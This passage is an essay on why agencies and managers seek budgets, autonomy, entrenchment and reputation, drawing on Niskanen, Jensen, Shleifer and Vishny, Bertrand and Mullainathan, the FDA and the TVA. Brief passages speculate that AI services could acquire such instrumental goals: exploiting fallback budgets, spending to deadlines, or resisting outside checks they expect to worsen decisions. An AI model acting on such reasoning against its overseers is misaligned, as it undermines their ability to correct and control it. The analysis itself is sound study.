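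This pattern can arise without selfishness, even if purchases like the new furniture look selfish. Liebman and Mahoney get it from a model in which the agency values each purchase exactly as Congress does. In their model, it is enough that the budget expires, that the agency is somewhat unsure what it will need later in the year, and that returns diminish, so the most useful purchases come first.

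A health agency with $12 million for the year might hold back $3 million in case of a flu outbreak. If there is no outbreak, the agency reaches the last week of the year with $3 million and only minor uses for it, such as replacing office computers that still work. If the new computers are worth $1 million to the public, Congress would rather have the $3 million back. But from the agency's point of view, returning the money achieves nothing, so it buys the computers for the $1 million worth of good they do.

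The officials in this example would buy the computers even if they didn't care about their own comfort or careers, as long as they ignored what the Treasury could do with the money. Most agencies are instructed to improve health or maintain roads, not to weigh their work against everyone else's. A program instructed to get as much health as possible out of this year's budget would buy the computers too, unless it were also told to count money returned to the Treasury as a benefit.

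Officials may also worry that Congress will take unspent money as a sign that they need less and cut their next budget. Liebman and Mahoney leave this out of their basic model but note that it would strengthen the incentive to spend. We can't infer officials' motives from this worry, because those who enjoy running a large office and those who worry about the next outbreak would both want to avoid a smaller budget.

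The Department of Justice is an exception. It has special permission to carry unspent IT money over into the next year, and its IT spending shows no year-end surge or drop in quality. Its other purchases are much more concentrated at the end of the year. Justice Department officials are presumably as ambitious as officials elsewhere, but they spend differently where the rule is different. Liebman and Mahoney caution that the finding on quality comes from one agency and a small number of contracts. The department's spending pattern is also consistent with self-interest, since officials who like having slack would rather save the money than waste it.

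In their simulations, a general right to carry over unspent money would let Congress achieve as much with 87 cents as it now does with a dollar. Even a three-month grace period would bring almost three-quarters of that gain. But if Congress cut each agency's next budget by the full amount saved, agencies would have no reason to save and would go back to spending everything in September.

### Self-interest and belief in the mission

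These tests support the self-interest explanation less than its popularity suggests. The clearest results, from Oregon and from year-end spending, depend on rules that would affect selfish and unselfish officials alike. In the study of ordinary staff salaries, researchers found no personal reward. This isn't enough to reject the explanation, because heads of bureaus may gain status or an easier life, which are harder to measure than pay.

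Belief in the mission is a plausible alternative explanation. People who think bridge safety is badly neglected are more likely than others to apply to a bridge bureau, and some of them end up running it. They will then ask in good faith for more than the legislature wants to spend. By Weimer's account, Niskanen admitted to having been a zealot in government, although for efficiency rather than for a bureau's output. *Pro-social motivation, effort and the call to public service* cites a 2007 argument by the economist Canice Prendergast that officials who care about the public can be too generous to the people their programs serve.

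There is also little direct evidence for this alternative. Moynihan's experiment found no effect, and the health officials in Dolan's survey did not put health first. These results raise the possibility that many officials have no general wish for a larger budget and press for money mainly when a threatened cut or a deadline gives them a specific reason. If so, Niskanen's budget maximizer poorly describes the average official, whatever the motive.

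Comparing school superintendents close to retirement with younger ones would be a good test of whether career ambition is the main reason they exploit a low fallback. Those close to retirement have little to gain personally from next year's budget, but they may care about the schools as much as ever. If they exploited a low fallback as fully as their younger colleagues did, ambition could hardly be the main reason. Ladha and colleagues' data describe the districts and their voters, not the superintendents, so they don't allow this comparison.

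An AI service with an open-ended task and a budget to request could learn the advantage of a low fallback budget, or of spending everything by September, even with no career to advance. But the tests, like Niskanen's model, don't show whether services with narrower jobs would do the same, because in every case someone already had the job of asking for money or spending it.

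## Oil companies in the 1980s: managers who spent cash instead of returning it

When a company wastes money, its shareholders can sell their shares to a buyer who will replace the managers, a remedy that Congress lacks. In the United States, the threat of being replaced this way grew in the early 1980s and then weakened as many states passed laws against hostile takeovers, so economists could see how managers behaved when their jobs became safer. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) contributed most to the debate about what managers do with spare money, and it used the oil industry as a leading example.

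Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and companies expanded because they expected further increases. Then consumption fell while interest rates and exploration costs rose, leaving the industry with more refineries and reserves than it needed. Existing wells still made the industry very profitable, even though new ones were poor investments. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the top 200 firms in a business magazine's survey.

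### Free cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after funding every project with a positive net present value, meaning every project whose future income is worth more than the project costs. Investors value future income by discounting it at the cost of capital, the return they could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

Take a company that receives 100 this year and has worthwhile projects costing 40, so that its free cash flow is 60. The best remaining project earns 5 percent a year for ever, but the cost of capital is 10 percent. If the managers put the 60 into that project, it brings in 3 a year, and investors value that income at

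3 / 0.10 = 30

Shareholders would have had 60 if the company had paid the money out, so the investment destroys half of that value. The accounts would still show a profit every year. Jensen cites estimates for the oil industry in the early 1980s that were only a little better than this example. Each dollar spent on exploration and development produced future income worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents.

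The managers who make such an investment bear little of the loss. If a manager owns a share s of the company, the investment destroys value L, and running a larger company is worth b to the manager personally, then the manager gains by investing whenever

b > sL

A chief executive with 2 percent of the shares loses only 0.6 of the 30. Most chief executives of large public companies are in roughly this position. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of their company.

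Jensen gave several reasons why b might be large. Growth gives managers control over more resources, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Keeping cash also spares them from asking investors for more, which would invite scrutiny. Many firms also reward middle managers, whose jobs are much narrower, with promotion rather than bonuses, and these firms have to keep growing to create enough senior posts.

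### What the oil companies did with the money

Oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought an electrical manufacturer and an office equipment company, and three other oil companies bought mining firms. Jensen counted these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, but he attributed the poor results partly to bad luck, since the minerals industry collapsed.

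Takeovers then forced the industry to shrink. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* calls the investor Boone Pickens's raids on Cities Service and Phillips Petroleum classic examples. Three large mergers, including Chevron's with Gulf, brought shareholders gains of more than $17 billion. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. The three companies bought back between 25 and 53 percent of their shares and made major cuts in capital spending, including exploration. Their shareholders gained 20 to 35 percent. Diamond-Shamrock instead cut its dividend and increased exploration, and its market value fell by 2 percent on the day it announced the changes.

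Many companies borrowed to make these payments. Jensen thought the debt itself was useful because managers can cut a promised dividend increase later, but if they miss an interest payment, the lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American firms more efficient.

The oil case alone is weak evidence of selfishness. Some of the gains from restructuring may have been tax savings, and executives may have believed that oil prices would recover. Investors evidently disagreed, since oil companies' share prices tended to fall from 1975 to 1981 when they announced more exploration, whereas investors in other industries welcomed higher investment. But investors' doubts don't explain why managers kept drilling. A planning service with the standing task of finding oil might have kept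 drilling too, as the assigned-goal explanation predicts.

Jensen's account of the resistance to cutbacks depends more clearly on personal stakes. Canceling a project threatens the careers of the people working on it, so in Jensen's view the cuts often didn't happen until a takeover bid created a crisis.

### Empire-building and entrenchment

Economists had written about managers' desire for growth long before Jensen. Empire-building is expansion that managers pursue at the owners' expense, for the pay, power or prestige of running something larger. William Baumol argued in 1959 that managers try to increase sales rather than profits. In 1964 Robin Marris developed a theory of firms whose managers seek growth, and Oliver Williamson described managers who like having a large staff. These managers resemble Niskanen's bureau head.

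Managers entrench themselves by making themselves hard to remove. They can do this openly, for example with rules that obstruct a takeover, but *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) focuses mainly on investments that look ordinary. In its example, a railroad has plenty of free cash flow and a chief executive who is good at running railroads. The shareholders would be better off with a dividend, but the chief executive upgrades the tracks instead, because the more the company has invested in railroads, the more it would lose by hiring someone else.

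Some invented numbers show how this works. Let I be the amount invested in the tracks. The railroad earns 20√I under the current chief executive and would earn 16√I under the best available replacement, so its value after paying for the tracks is

20√I − I

This is highest at I = 100, where the railroad is worth 100. Once the company has spent the money and can't recover it, the board compares only what each manager would earn from the railroad. Suppose it pays the chief executive a tenth of the difference between the two managers, or 0.4√I. A chief executive who also owns 5 percent of the shares does best by investing about 190. Compared with investing 100, this raises the chief executive's pay from 4 to about 5.5 and lowers the railroad's value before that pay from 100 to about 86. The board is still right to keep the chief executive, because anyone else would earn less from the new tracks.

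The same reasoning applies to much narrower jobs, where a person can be as entrenched as a chief executive. Shleifer and Vishny mention a secretary who designs a filing system that no one else can understand, and a plant manager who is always halfway through a project that only that manager can finish.

In this model, managers pursue growth only to keep their jobs, and a company may even be too small in areas where its chief executive is weak. Shleifer and Vishny leave open whether managers ultimately want wealth, fame or comfort. A manager who feared that any successor would neglect safety could have the same reason to become irreplaceable. Shleifer and Vishny also concede that their theory is very hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that managers spend money on whatever they enjoy.

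### Companies that won lawsuits

A large lawsuit payment is a good test of what managers do with spare cash, because it gives a company money without giving it better projects. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, searched newspaper indexes for such cases and narrowed 110 companies to 11. In most of them, the dispute concerned a discontinued product or past events that no longer affected the business. The median award, after taxes and legal fees, was 22 percent of the company's assets.

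These companies had few good uses for the money. The median company's market value was only 52 percent of the book value of its assets, a sign that investors expected little from further investment. Managers serving the shareholders should have paid out most of the award, but the median increase in dividends was zero. Companies bought back some shares, mostly from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. The companies also borrowed more. The median company spent about as much on acquisitions over the next few years as it had won in court.

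The more troubled companies bought businesses in new fields. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. Within two years it had sold two of its three new businesses. Blanchard and colleagues estimated that, three years after the award, the median company was worth $31 million less than if it had put its investment money in an account earning 10 percent.

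The acquisitions don't prove that the managers were selfish, because keeping a company alive might be a goal in itself. Their pay is better evidence. The top three executives received extra cash equal to a median of 16 percent of the award, even though lawyers had won the cases, as Blanchard and colleagues remark. An executive concerned only with the company's survival would have had no reason to take that money out of it.

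Three companies made no significant acquisitions after winning, and all three merged with other firms within three years. Blanchard and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that a company holding cash attracts managers elsewhere who want to expand, so even managers who would rather not waste money may have to do so to keep their company independent. The selection explanation also fits, since the companies that remained independent were those that had spent the money. But three mergers are far too few to establish either explanation.

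### Studies of larger groups of companies

The oil price fell sharply in 1986, leaving oil companies with less cash to spend. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, looked at their non-oil subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' prospects had not changed, but the parent companies cut investment in them compared with the rest of their industries. They mainly cut investment in subsidiaries that the rest of the company had been subsidizing in 1985.

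If Lamont is right, subsidiaries had been getting money because the parent had it, as Jensen would expect. But a well-run company that found borrowing expensive would also have to cut back when cash ran short. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, disputed the finding itself, arguing that most of the companies still had plenty of cash and few behaved as if they were short of it.

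*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) gives better evidence about motives. It found that conglomerates, companies with many unrelated businesses, allocated investment among their divisions worse where the managers owned little of the company. The inequality b > sL predicts this, since a manager with a small s loses little from waste. By 1994, 32 percent of these conglomerates were still independent and diversified, 33 percent had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and nearly all the rest had new owners.

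In 2003 Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick reported that companies with stronger shareholder rights had earned higher stock returns in the 1990s than companies with weaker ones. Later researchers questioned whether shareholder rights caused the difference, partly because the two groups of companies were in different industries. Even a reliable difference in returns would not show whether badly supervised managers build too much or do too little.

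### Managers protected from takeover

Bertrand and Mullainathan studied that question using the "business combination" laws that 30 states passed between 1985 and 1991 to deter takeovers. These laws prevented a raider who had bought a large stake in a company from merging with it or selling its assets for three to five years, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Raiders often relied on such sales to repay the loans that funded the takeover, so the laws gave managers something close to a veto.

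A company comes under the law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where its factories are. Suppose two factories are in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection, but both factories faced the same local economy. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore use factories like the second as a comparison for factories like the first. They did this with about 224,000 annual records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

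Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers with more protection both built and bought fewer plants, the opposite of what we would expect if managers wanted empires. On average, about 6.5 percent of plants were new to their company in any year, and the laws reduced this by about 1.9 percentage points (about 1 point in a different statistical model). Managers also closed or sold fewer plants. About 9 percent of plants normally left their company each year, and the laws reduced this by about 2.5 points.

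These changes roughly canceled out, so the laws had no clear effect on the size of companies. The estimated change in employment was a 0.8 percent fall, but the margin of error includes growth of up to about 3 percent. Capital spending at existing plants did not change noticeably.

The laws raised production workers' wages by about 1 percent and office staff's wages by about 4 percent. Productivity fell, and the return on capital dropped by about 0.8 percentage points from an average of 21 percent, so the higher pay had not made the plants more efficient.

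Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager would rather have a quiet life than build an empire. Closing a plant means laying people off and perhaps fighting a union, while opening one means finding a good project, learning about a new market and stirring up rivalries among the company's managers. A manager who no longer fears a takeover can avoid both, and paying generous wages helps to avoid conflict with workers.

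Employment in head offices and other support offices rose by roughly 10 percent, which does look like empire-building and fits Williamson's description of managers who like having more staff. The evidence for this result is weaker, because it comes from only four years of data and Bertrand and Mullainathan could not compare offices in the same state.

### Doubts about the laws as a test

The laws may not have protected managers as much as this interpretation requires. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge an earlier study that found little evidence that such laws made takeovers less frequent, though raiders had to pay more after the laws passed. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argued in 2018 that a law's effect depended on a company's existing defenses, other state laws and court decisions. They also pointed out that some companies had lobbied for the laws, so those companies are a poor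 basis for a natural experiment.

The timing mostly supports the view that the laws caused the changes. Wages and plant closures changed only after the laws passed. But in the year before a law passed, the companies it would cover added more new plants than usual, so something besides the laws may have been affecting their plans. The later decline was more than a return to normal, because these companies then added fewer plants than they had before that increase.

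Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, used the same laws and reached a similar view of managers. They concluded that competition limits managerial slack, presumably because a company with strong rivals has little room for it. In a passage quoted by the blog post *Competition and managerial slack* (2009), they report that the laws had no effect on capital spending, asset growth or the number of acquisitions. This supports the finding that protected managers don't generally expand, but it isn't independent confirmation, because any flaw in using the laws as a test would affect both studies.

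Managers may also have been cautious rather than lazy. *Playing It Safe* (2014) uses these laws to study managers who avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. A new plant can fail and damage a manager's career, so cautious and lazy managers might both avoid building one, and it would be hard to tell them apart by the number of plants alone.

### Why protected companies did not grow

Protection from takeover mainly reduced managers' risk of losing their jobs. It left the company's products and customers unchanged, but the managers behaved differently. This is good evidence for the self-interest explanation, and stronger than anything in the studies of government officials, because the managers' personal stake itself changed. The higher wages are harder to interpret. Managers may have raised wages to avoid conflict with workers, or they may have cared about their workers and finally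 felt free to pay them more.

The result also counts against the idea that large organizations grow whenever nothing stops them. Protected managers had more freedom to expand, but on average they didn't use it. The oil companies of the 1970s did expand, but they had unusual amounts of cash and, at first, good reason to expect higher prices. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that other studies found more empire-building because they looked at managers who make acquisitions, who are more likely than others to be empire-builders.

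Self-preservation seems to have been more common than growth. Executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's antitakeover law, and the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. The company behind such a law typically expected a takeover, and legislators often passed the law in an emergency session. A company can work hard to stay independent without trying to grow, so the two tendencies need separate evidence.

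Managers' preference for a quiet life gives only limited reassurance about AI services. The managers' own dislike of effort, conflict or risk probably held these companies back, and that dislike is as much a personal stake as the desire for a bigger salary. A planning service with no such dislikes would find it no harder to open ten plants than to open none, so whether it opened them would depend on its instructions, as it did for the unselfish head of the bridge bureau.

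## The FBI and the FDA: agencies that guard autonomy and reputation

Public agencies also sometimes turn down growth. J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) until his death in 1972, resisted taking on drug enforcement, though it would have brought more agents and more money. The budget-maximizing agency head in Niskanen's model would have accepted the work. The FBI gained authority over drug cases only in 1982.

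### Work that Hoover did not want

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used this case in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy* to argue that agencies are not naturally expansionist. Hoover feared that drug work would corrupt the FBI's agents. People who buy and sell drugs don't call the police and want the case solved, as victims of a bank robbery do, so agents have to work with informants, cash and the drugs themselves, and some will be tempted. According to a Kirkus review of Wilson's 1978 book *The Investigators*, the same worry helps explain why the FBI long preferred "gangster" cases to organized crime.

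According to Wilson, agencies fight mostly over autonomy, or "turf". An agency has autonomy when no rival does the same work and few outsiders can tell it how to do that work. It then spends less effort negotiating with other departments and placating critics, and its staff can agree on what their job is. Agency heads therefore have reason to avoid joint projects, tasks unlike their agency's main work, and tasks that will anger half the public whatever the agency does.

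Wilson had already put the point more strongly in 1978, writing that officials are moved by "the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets, new powers", in a passage quoted by The New York Sun. He knew the FBI first-hand from informally advising its director Clarence Kelley, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Investigators*. But Kelley took over in 1973, so this experience is better evidence about the FBI after Hoover than about Hoover's own reasons.

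Hoover was willing to expand the FBI. In 1940 it set up a foreign intelligence service for the Western Hemisphere, and after the war he wanted to extend the service to the rest of the world. So the refusals suggest that he was selective about growth rather than opposed to it, accepting new work that suited the FBI and avoiding work that might disgrace it.

Even a director with no fame or career to protect might have refused drug work, because if some agents took bribes, juries might stop believing FBI agents in other cases, such as kidnappings. But this reason depends on the self-interest of the agents who might take the bribes. If software with no use for money did the investigating, the director would have one less reason to refuse.

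### Dunleavy's senior officials

Patrick Dunleavy, of the London School of Economics, thought senior officials have little to gain from most of the money in their budgets. In a 1985 article and the 1991 book *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*, he divided budgets by where the money goes. The core budget pays for the agency's own staff, offices and equipment. The bureau budget adds payments to people and firms outside government, such as pensions and building contracts. The program budget adds money the agency passes to other public bodies.

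Suppose a pensions office and a police force each have a program budget of £1 billion. The pensions office spends £30 million on itself and pays out the rest, while the police force spends nearly everything on itself. If both budgets grow by 10 percent and are divided the same way as before, the police force gets almost £100 million more for officers, cars and stations, while the pensions office gets £3 million more for itself and pays the other £97 million to pensioners. A pensions chief who wants a bigger office therefore has little reason to campaign for higher pensions.

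The incentive to seek a bigger core budget also depends on rank. Junior staff may gain jobs and promotions from an increase, but one clerk has almost no influence over it. Senior officials have the influence, but they already have secure, well-paid posts and have to argue for the increase themselves. A larger budget benefits everyone in the office whether or not they helped to win it, so each of them can leave the work to someone else.

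Dunleavy thought that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budget. They would rather advise ministers in a small, prestigious office than manage thousands of people who process claims, go on strike and attract complaints. So they will try to hand routine work to contractors or separate agencies, even if their own budget shrinks. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping.

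Britain's Next Steps program, which began in 1988, seemed to fit. It moved routine government work into executive agencies with their own managers, while the senior policy advisers stayed in the ministries. Within a decade, most civil servants worked in the agencies. But the program came from Margaret Thatcher's Efficiency Unit and had her support, so the advisers may simply have accepted a reform that suited them.

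Bureau-shaping still explains officials' behavior by self-interest, but they seek interesting work and status instead of money. It also suggests a way to tell motives apart. Dunleavy's official would give up some of the £97 million for pensioners to get a better £3 million office. An official devoted to reducing poverty would do the opposite. So would a planning service with that task, because software that doesn't get bored has no reason to hand claims to someone else and keep the policy papers.

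### Thalidomide and the FDA's reputation

Other agencies need people to trust their judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and few people can check its decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power rests largely on its reputation, meaning what groups such as doctors, companies, patients and Congress believe about its abilities and intentions.

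Much of that reputation comes from the FDA's handling of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for nausea. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. At the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency a month earlier, objected repeatedly because the company's evidence of safety was poor. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States, where the company had given out samples for testing.

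In July 1962 the *Washington Post* presented Kelsey as a heroine on its front page. Three months later Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work and ended automatic approval. FDA scientists had been tightening the agency's standards through the 1950s, so Carpenter did not think the scandal created them. But the scandal gave those scientists public support that companies found hard to oppose.

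Reviews then became slower. The Harvard News Office (2008) reports that the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months in the late 1950s, but added new procedures after thalidomide and similar failures. Such caution protects the agency's reputation because reporters can find the victims of a dangerous drug it approved, while patients who die waiting for a good drug usually seem to have died only of their disease.

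But patients can draw attention to the delay. Carpenter reported in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs sooner when the disease had wealthier patient organizations and more press coverage. Officials who cared only about health would hurry drugs for severe diseases whether or not anyone complained. The finding therefore suggests that public pressure matters, although wealthy organizations may also help by explaining what patients need or finding volunteers for trials.

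### Approvals just before the deadline

In 1992 the FDA gave up some of its control over timing in return for money. Under a new law, companies paid fees that the agency could use to hire reviewers, and the agency promised to finish at least 90 percent of reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a major improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to 10, for others. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars. Median review times fell from 26.6 months before the law to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

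Carpenter had modeled how such a deadline should affect a cautious agency. A simplified version looks just one month ahead. Let R be the damage to the FDA's reputation if it approves a harmful drug, δ the amount by which another month of review reduces the probability of that mistake, and w the monthly cost of complaints about delay. The FDA should keep reviewing as long as

δR > w

In the month before the deadline, waiting also brings the penalty D for being late, so the FDA should keep reviewing only if

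δR > w + D

If R = 1,000, δ = 0.015, w = 5 and D = 20, the FDA gains Rδ = 15 from another month of review. Without a deadline, it loses only w = 5 by waiting, so it continues the review. Just before a deadline, it would lose w + D = 25 by waiting, so it approves the drug. After the deadline, the penalty no longer depends on what the FDA does, so it again loses only 5 by waiting another month. Approvals should therefore bunch just before the deadline and fall off after it, and some of the drugs approved in the rush should have problems that a longer review would have caught.

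*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found this bunching in the records of 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008. It estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. Before the deadline existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals.

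The evidence on safety is weaker. In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of drugs approved close to the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug was withdrawn or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label. The FDA pointed out errors, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226. Those rates represent only about 13 drugs with severe problems in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missed warnings can change them noticeably.

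The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained errors and omitted obvious confounding factors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had a reason to defend the agency's reputation, but the corrections still deserve consideration. It seems safest to conclude that the deadlines made the FDA hurry and may have made some of its approvals less safe.

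Some of the hurry is unrelated to formal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approve unusually many drugs in December, though none of them seems to have an official year-end target. In the United States, December accounts for 15 percent of approvals. American approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects.

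Cohen and colleagues think that the rush comes from reviewers wanting to clear their desks before a break. The FDA cites its number of approvals when it asks Congress for money, but it counts them by fiscal year, so a rush meant to support its budget request should come in September. The reviewers' stake is small and personal, unrelated to the agency's budget or survival, and software that takes no holidays would not share it.

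### The FDA's losses since 2025

If reputation protects an agency, politicians should hesitate to weaken one that the public trusts. Recent events at the FDA are a hard test of that claim. A mass departure of staff in 2025 left the agency with more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that the commissioner resigned in May 2026 and an acting successor left in December. A Newsday commentary, *FDA turmoil* (2026), accuses the administration of tying some drug approvals to political considerations.

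The FDA's reputation evidently did not prevent these losses. It may still have made them smaller, or it may have declined before 2025, in which case, by Carpenter's argument, it would have protected the agency less. The White House also had to withdraw its nominee for commissioner when support among Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). That would support Carpenter's argument only if the senators were worried about the agency's standing. The FDA remains open, but the dependence explanation accounts for that at least as well, because drug companies can't sell new medicines without the agency's approval.

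### Trust as a means to the task

An agency can care about its reputation even if its staff aren't selfish. Suppose the FDA's only aim were to protect patients. If doctors stopped trusting its labels, they would miss real warnings, and if Congress lost confidence in its scientists, politicians might start choosing drugs themselves. Trust would then be an instrumental goal, and a commissioner with no career at stake would still guard it. Kirkus's review of Wilson's book makes a similar point about law enforcement managers, who in a democracy can't avoid worrying about critics and budget cuts.

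Autonomy can be useful in the same way. Gailmard and Patty (2007) modeled a civil service in which some officials care about policy and others don't. Becoming an expert takes effort, and officials who care about policy will make that effort only if they expect to have some say in decisions. Legislators who want expert advice therefore have to give up some control. In this model, the most public-spirited officials are the ones who value autonomy, because it is their reward for becoming experts.

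Officials' motives are easier to tell apart after a mistake. When an approved drug proves dangerous, officials who care about patients will usually want to warn them quickly, while those who signed the approval may want to avoid embarrassment. Carpenter described how the FDA office that approved drugs had more power than the staff who monitored them afterwards, which made approvals harder to reverse. But even officials who care about patients might delay a warning for fear that patients would stop taking safe drugs too. If warnings come sooner once the original reviewers have left, personal embarrassment is probably part of the cause of delays, since the agency has the same reputation to lose either way.

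An AI service that reviews one application and then stops would have no use for the FDA's future reputation. A service that managed the whole program might have a use for it if its task were to protect patients for years to come, and it could have reason to resist outside checks that it expected to lead to worse decisions. But if the FDA scored each reviewing service on punctuality, D would be part of the service's instructions, and approvals could bunch before the deadline even if no service had any information about the agency's reputation or budget.

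## The Tennessee Valley Authority and a university's budget: dependence on outsiders

A new agency has no reputation to protect it, so it may have to give up some autonomy to survive. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a public corporation outside any government department. Its job was to control floods, generate electricity and restore worn-out land in a river basin that covers parts of seven states. Private electricity companies opposed it, and other federal agencies wanted its programs. The interior secretary, Harold Ickes, tried to take over its work, according to Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*, an essay on the TVA's chairman David Lilienthal.

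### The TVA and the farm colleges

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described how the TVA found allies. The TVA made fertilizer and wanted farmers to try it. It paid the region's land-grant colleges, state institutions that taught agriculture, to run the program through the county agents who already advised farmers, rather than sending its own staff. The colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers and had many supporters in Congress.

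The colleges gained a say in what the TVA did. The TVA's agricultural staff came to share the colleges' outlook and sided with them against New Deal agencies that helped poor farmers and promoted soil conservation. Some TVA officials wanted to keep wide strips of land around the new reservoirs publicly owned for forests and recreation, but the agricultural staff successfully pressed the TVA to buy less land. Black land-grant colleges got no part in the program.

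Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organization brings outsiders into its leadership or decisions to head off a threat to its stability or existence. He distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders get visible positions but little power, from informal co-optation, in which they get real influence that no one officially acknowledges. The TVA co-opted the local farmers' associations formally and the colleges informally.

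Selznick has stronger evidence that the TVA's policies shifted than that it made the bargain to survive. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three original directors, was a former president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant college, and might have chosen the land-grant colleges as partners even if the TVA had had no enemies. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the TVA's early years, puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal and on "ruthless domination".

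The TVA kept control of some of its work. It built its dams almost entirely with its own staff, and during the Second World War it won approval for one of them over the opposition of Tennessee's senior senator. This fits Selznick's view that the concessions on farming protected the electricity program.

In 1944 Lilienthal published a book that presented the TVA's partnerships as democracy at work. Asterisk calls the book propaganda and credits it with keeping the TVA out of a cabinet department. Lilienthal was considering leaving then, so he was probably not just defending his job, though he still had a reputation to protect. A director who cared only about the valley could have made the same bargain to get the dams built. If software had filled every post at the TVA, the colleges and the Farm Bureau would still have wanted a say in its farm policy.

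### Resource dependence theory

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik developed a general theory of such bargains. They argued that no organization is self-sufficient, so each must manage its relations with the outsiders who supply what it needs. An organization depends heavily on a supplier if the resource is important, the supplier controls who gets it, and there are few alternatives. The resource can be money or materials, but also permission or political support.

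An organization's dependence on outsiders is the reverse of the dependence explanation, in which outsiders rely on the organization. The two kinds of dependence can reinforce each other, since colleges that received TVA money had a reason to defend the TVA.

The theory builds on the work of the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that one party's power over another comes from the second party's dependence on the first. Emerson thought that personal traits and possessions "have no place in a general theory" of power, because different ones matter in different relationships.

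A simple calculation shows how the three conditions work together. Suppose a clinic gets a share s of its income from the city, the city has a probability k of ending the grant next year, and the clinic could replace a share a of the lost money. Its expected loss, as a share of income, is

D = s × k × (1 − a)

If s is 0.6, k is 0.25 and a is 0.2, the clinic expects to lose 12 percent of its income. If it finds donors who would replace 80 percent of the grant, the expected loss falls to 3 percent. Spending up to 9 percent of its income on finding those donors would therefore make sense, even without counting the staff's salaries and careers.

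### Five ways to reduce dependence

The review *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009) organizes the research around five responses to dependence that Pfeffer and Salancik proposed. The most drastic is a merger. A clinic that relies on a hospital's laboratory could join the hospital, which would end the dependence but cost the clinic its autonomy. A less drastic response is an alliance, in which the clinic could share a new laboratory with other clinics and leave the arrangement later.

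The clinic could also invite a banker or a city official onto its board. Directors who sit on two boards pass information between them, and a funder with a seat may be slower to withdraw. This resembles Selznick's co-optation and carries the same risk that the newcomer will change the clinic's policies. Or the clinic could take political action, such as lobbying for a law that guarantees the grant.

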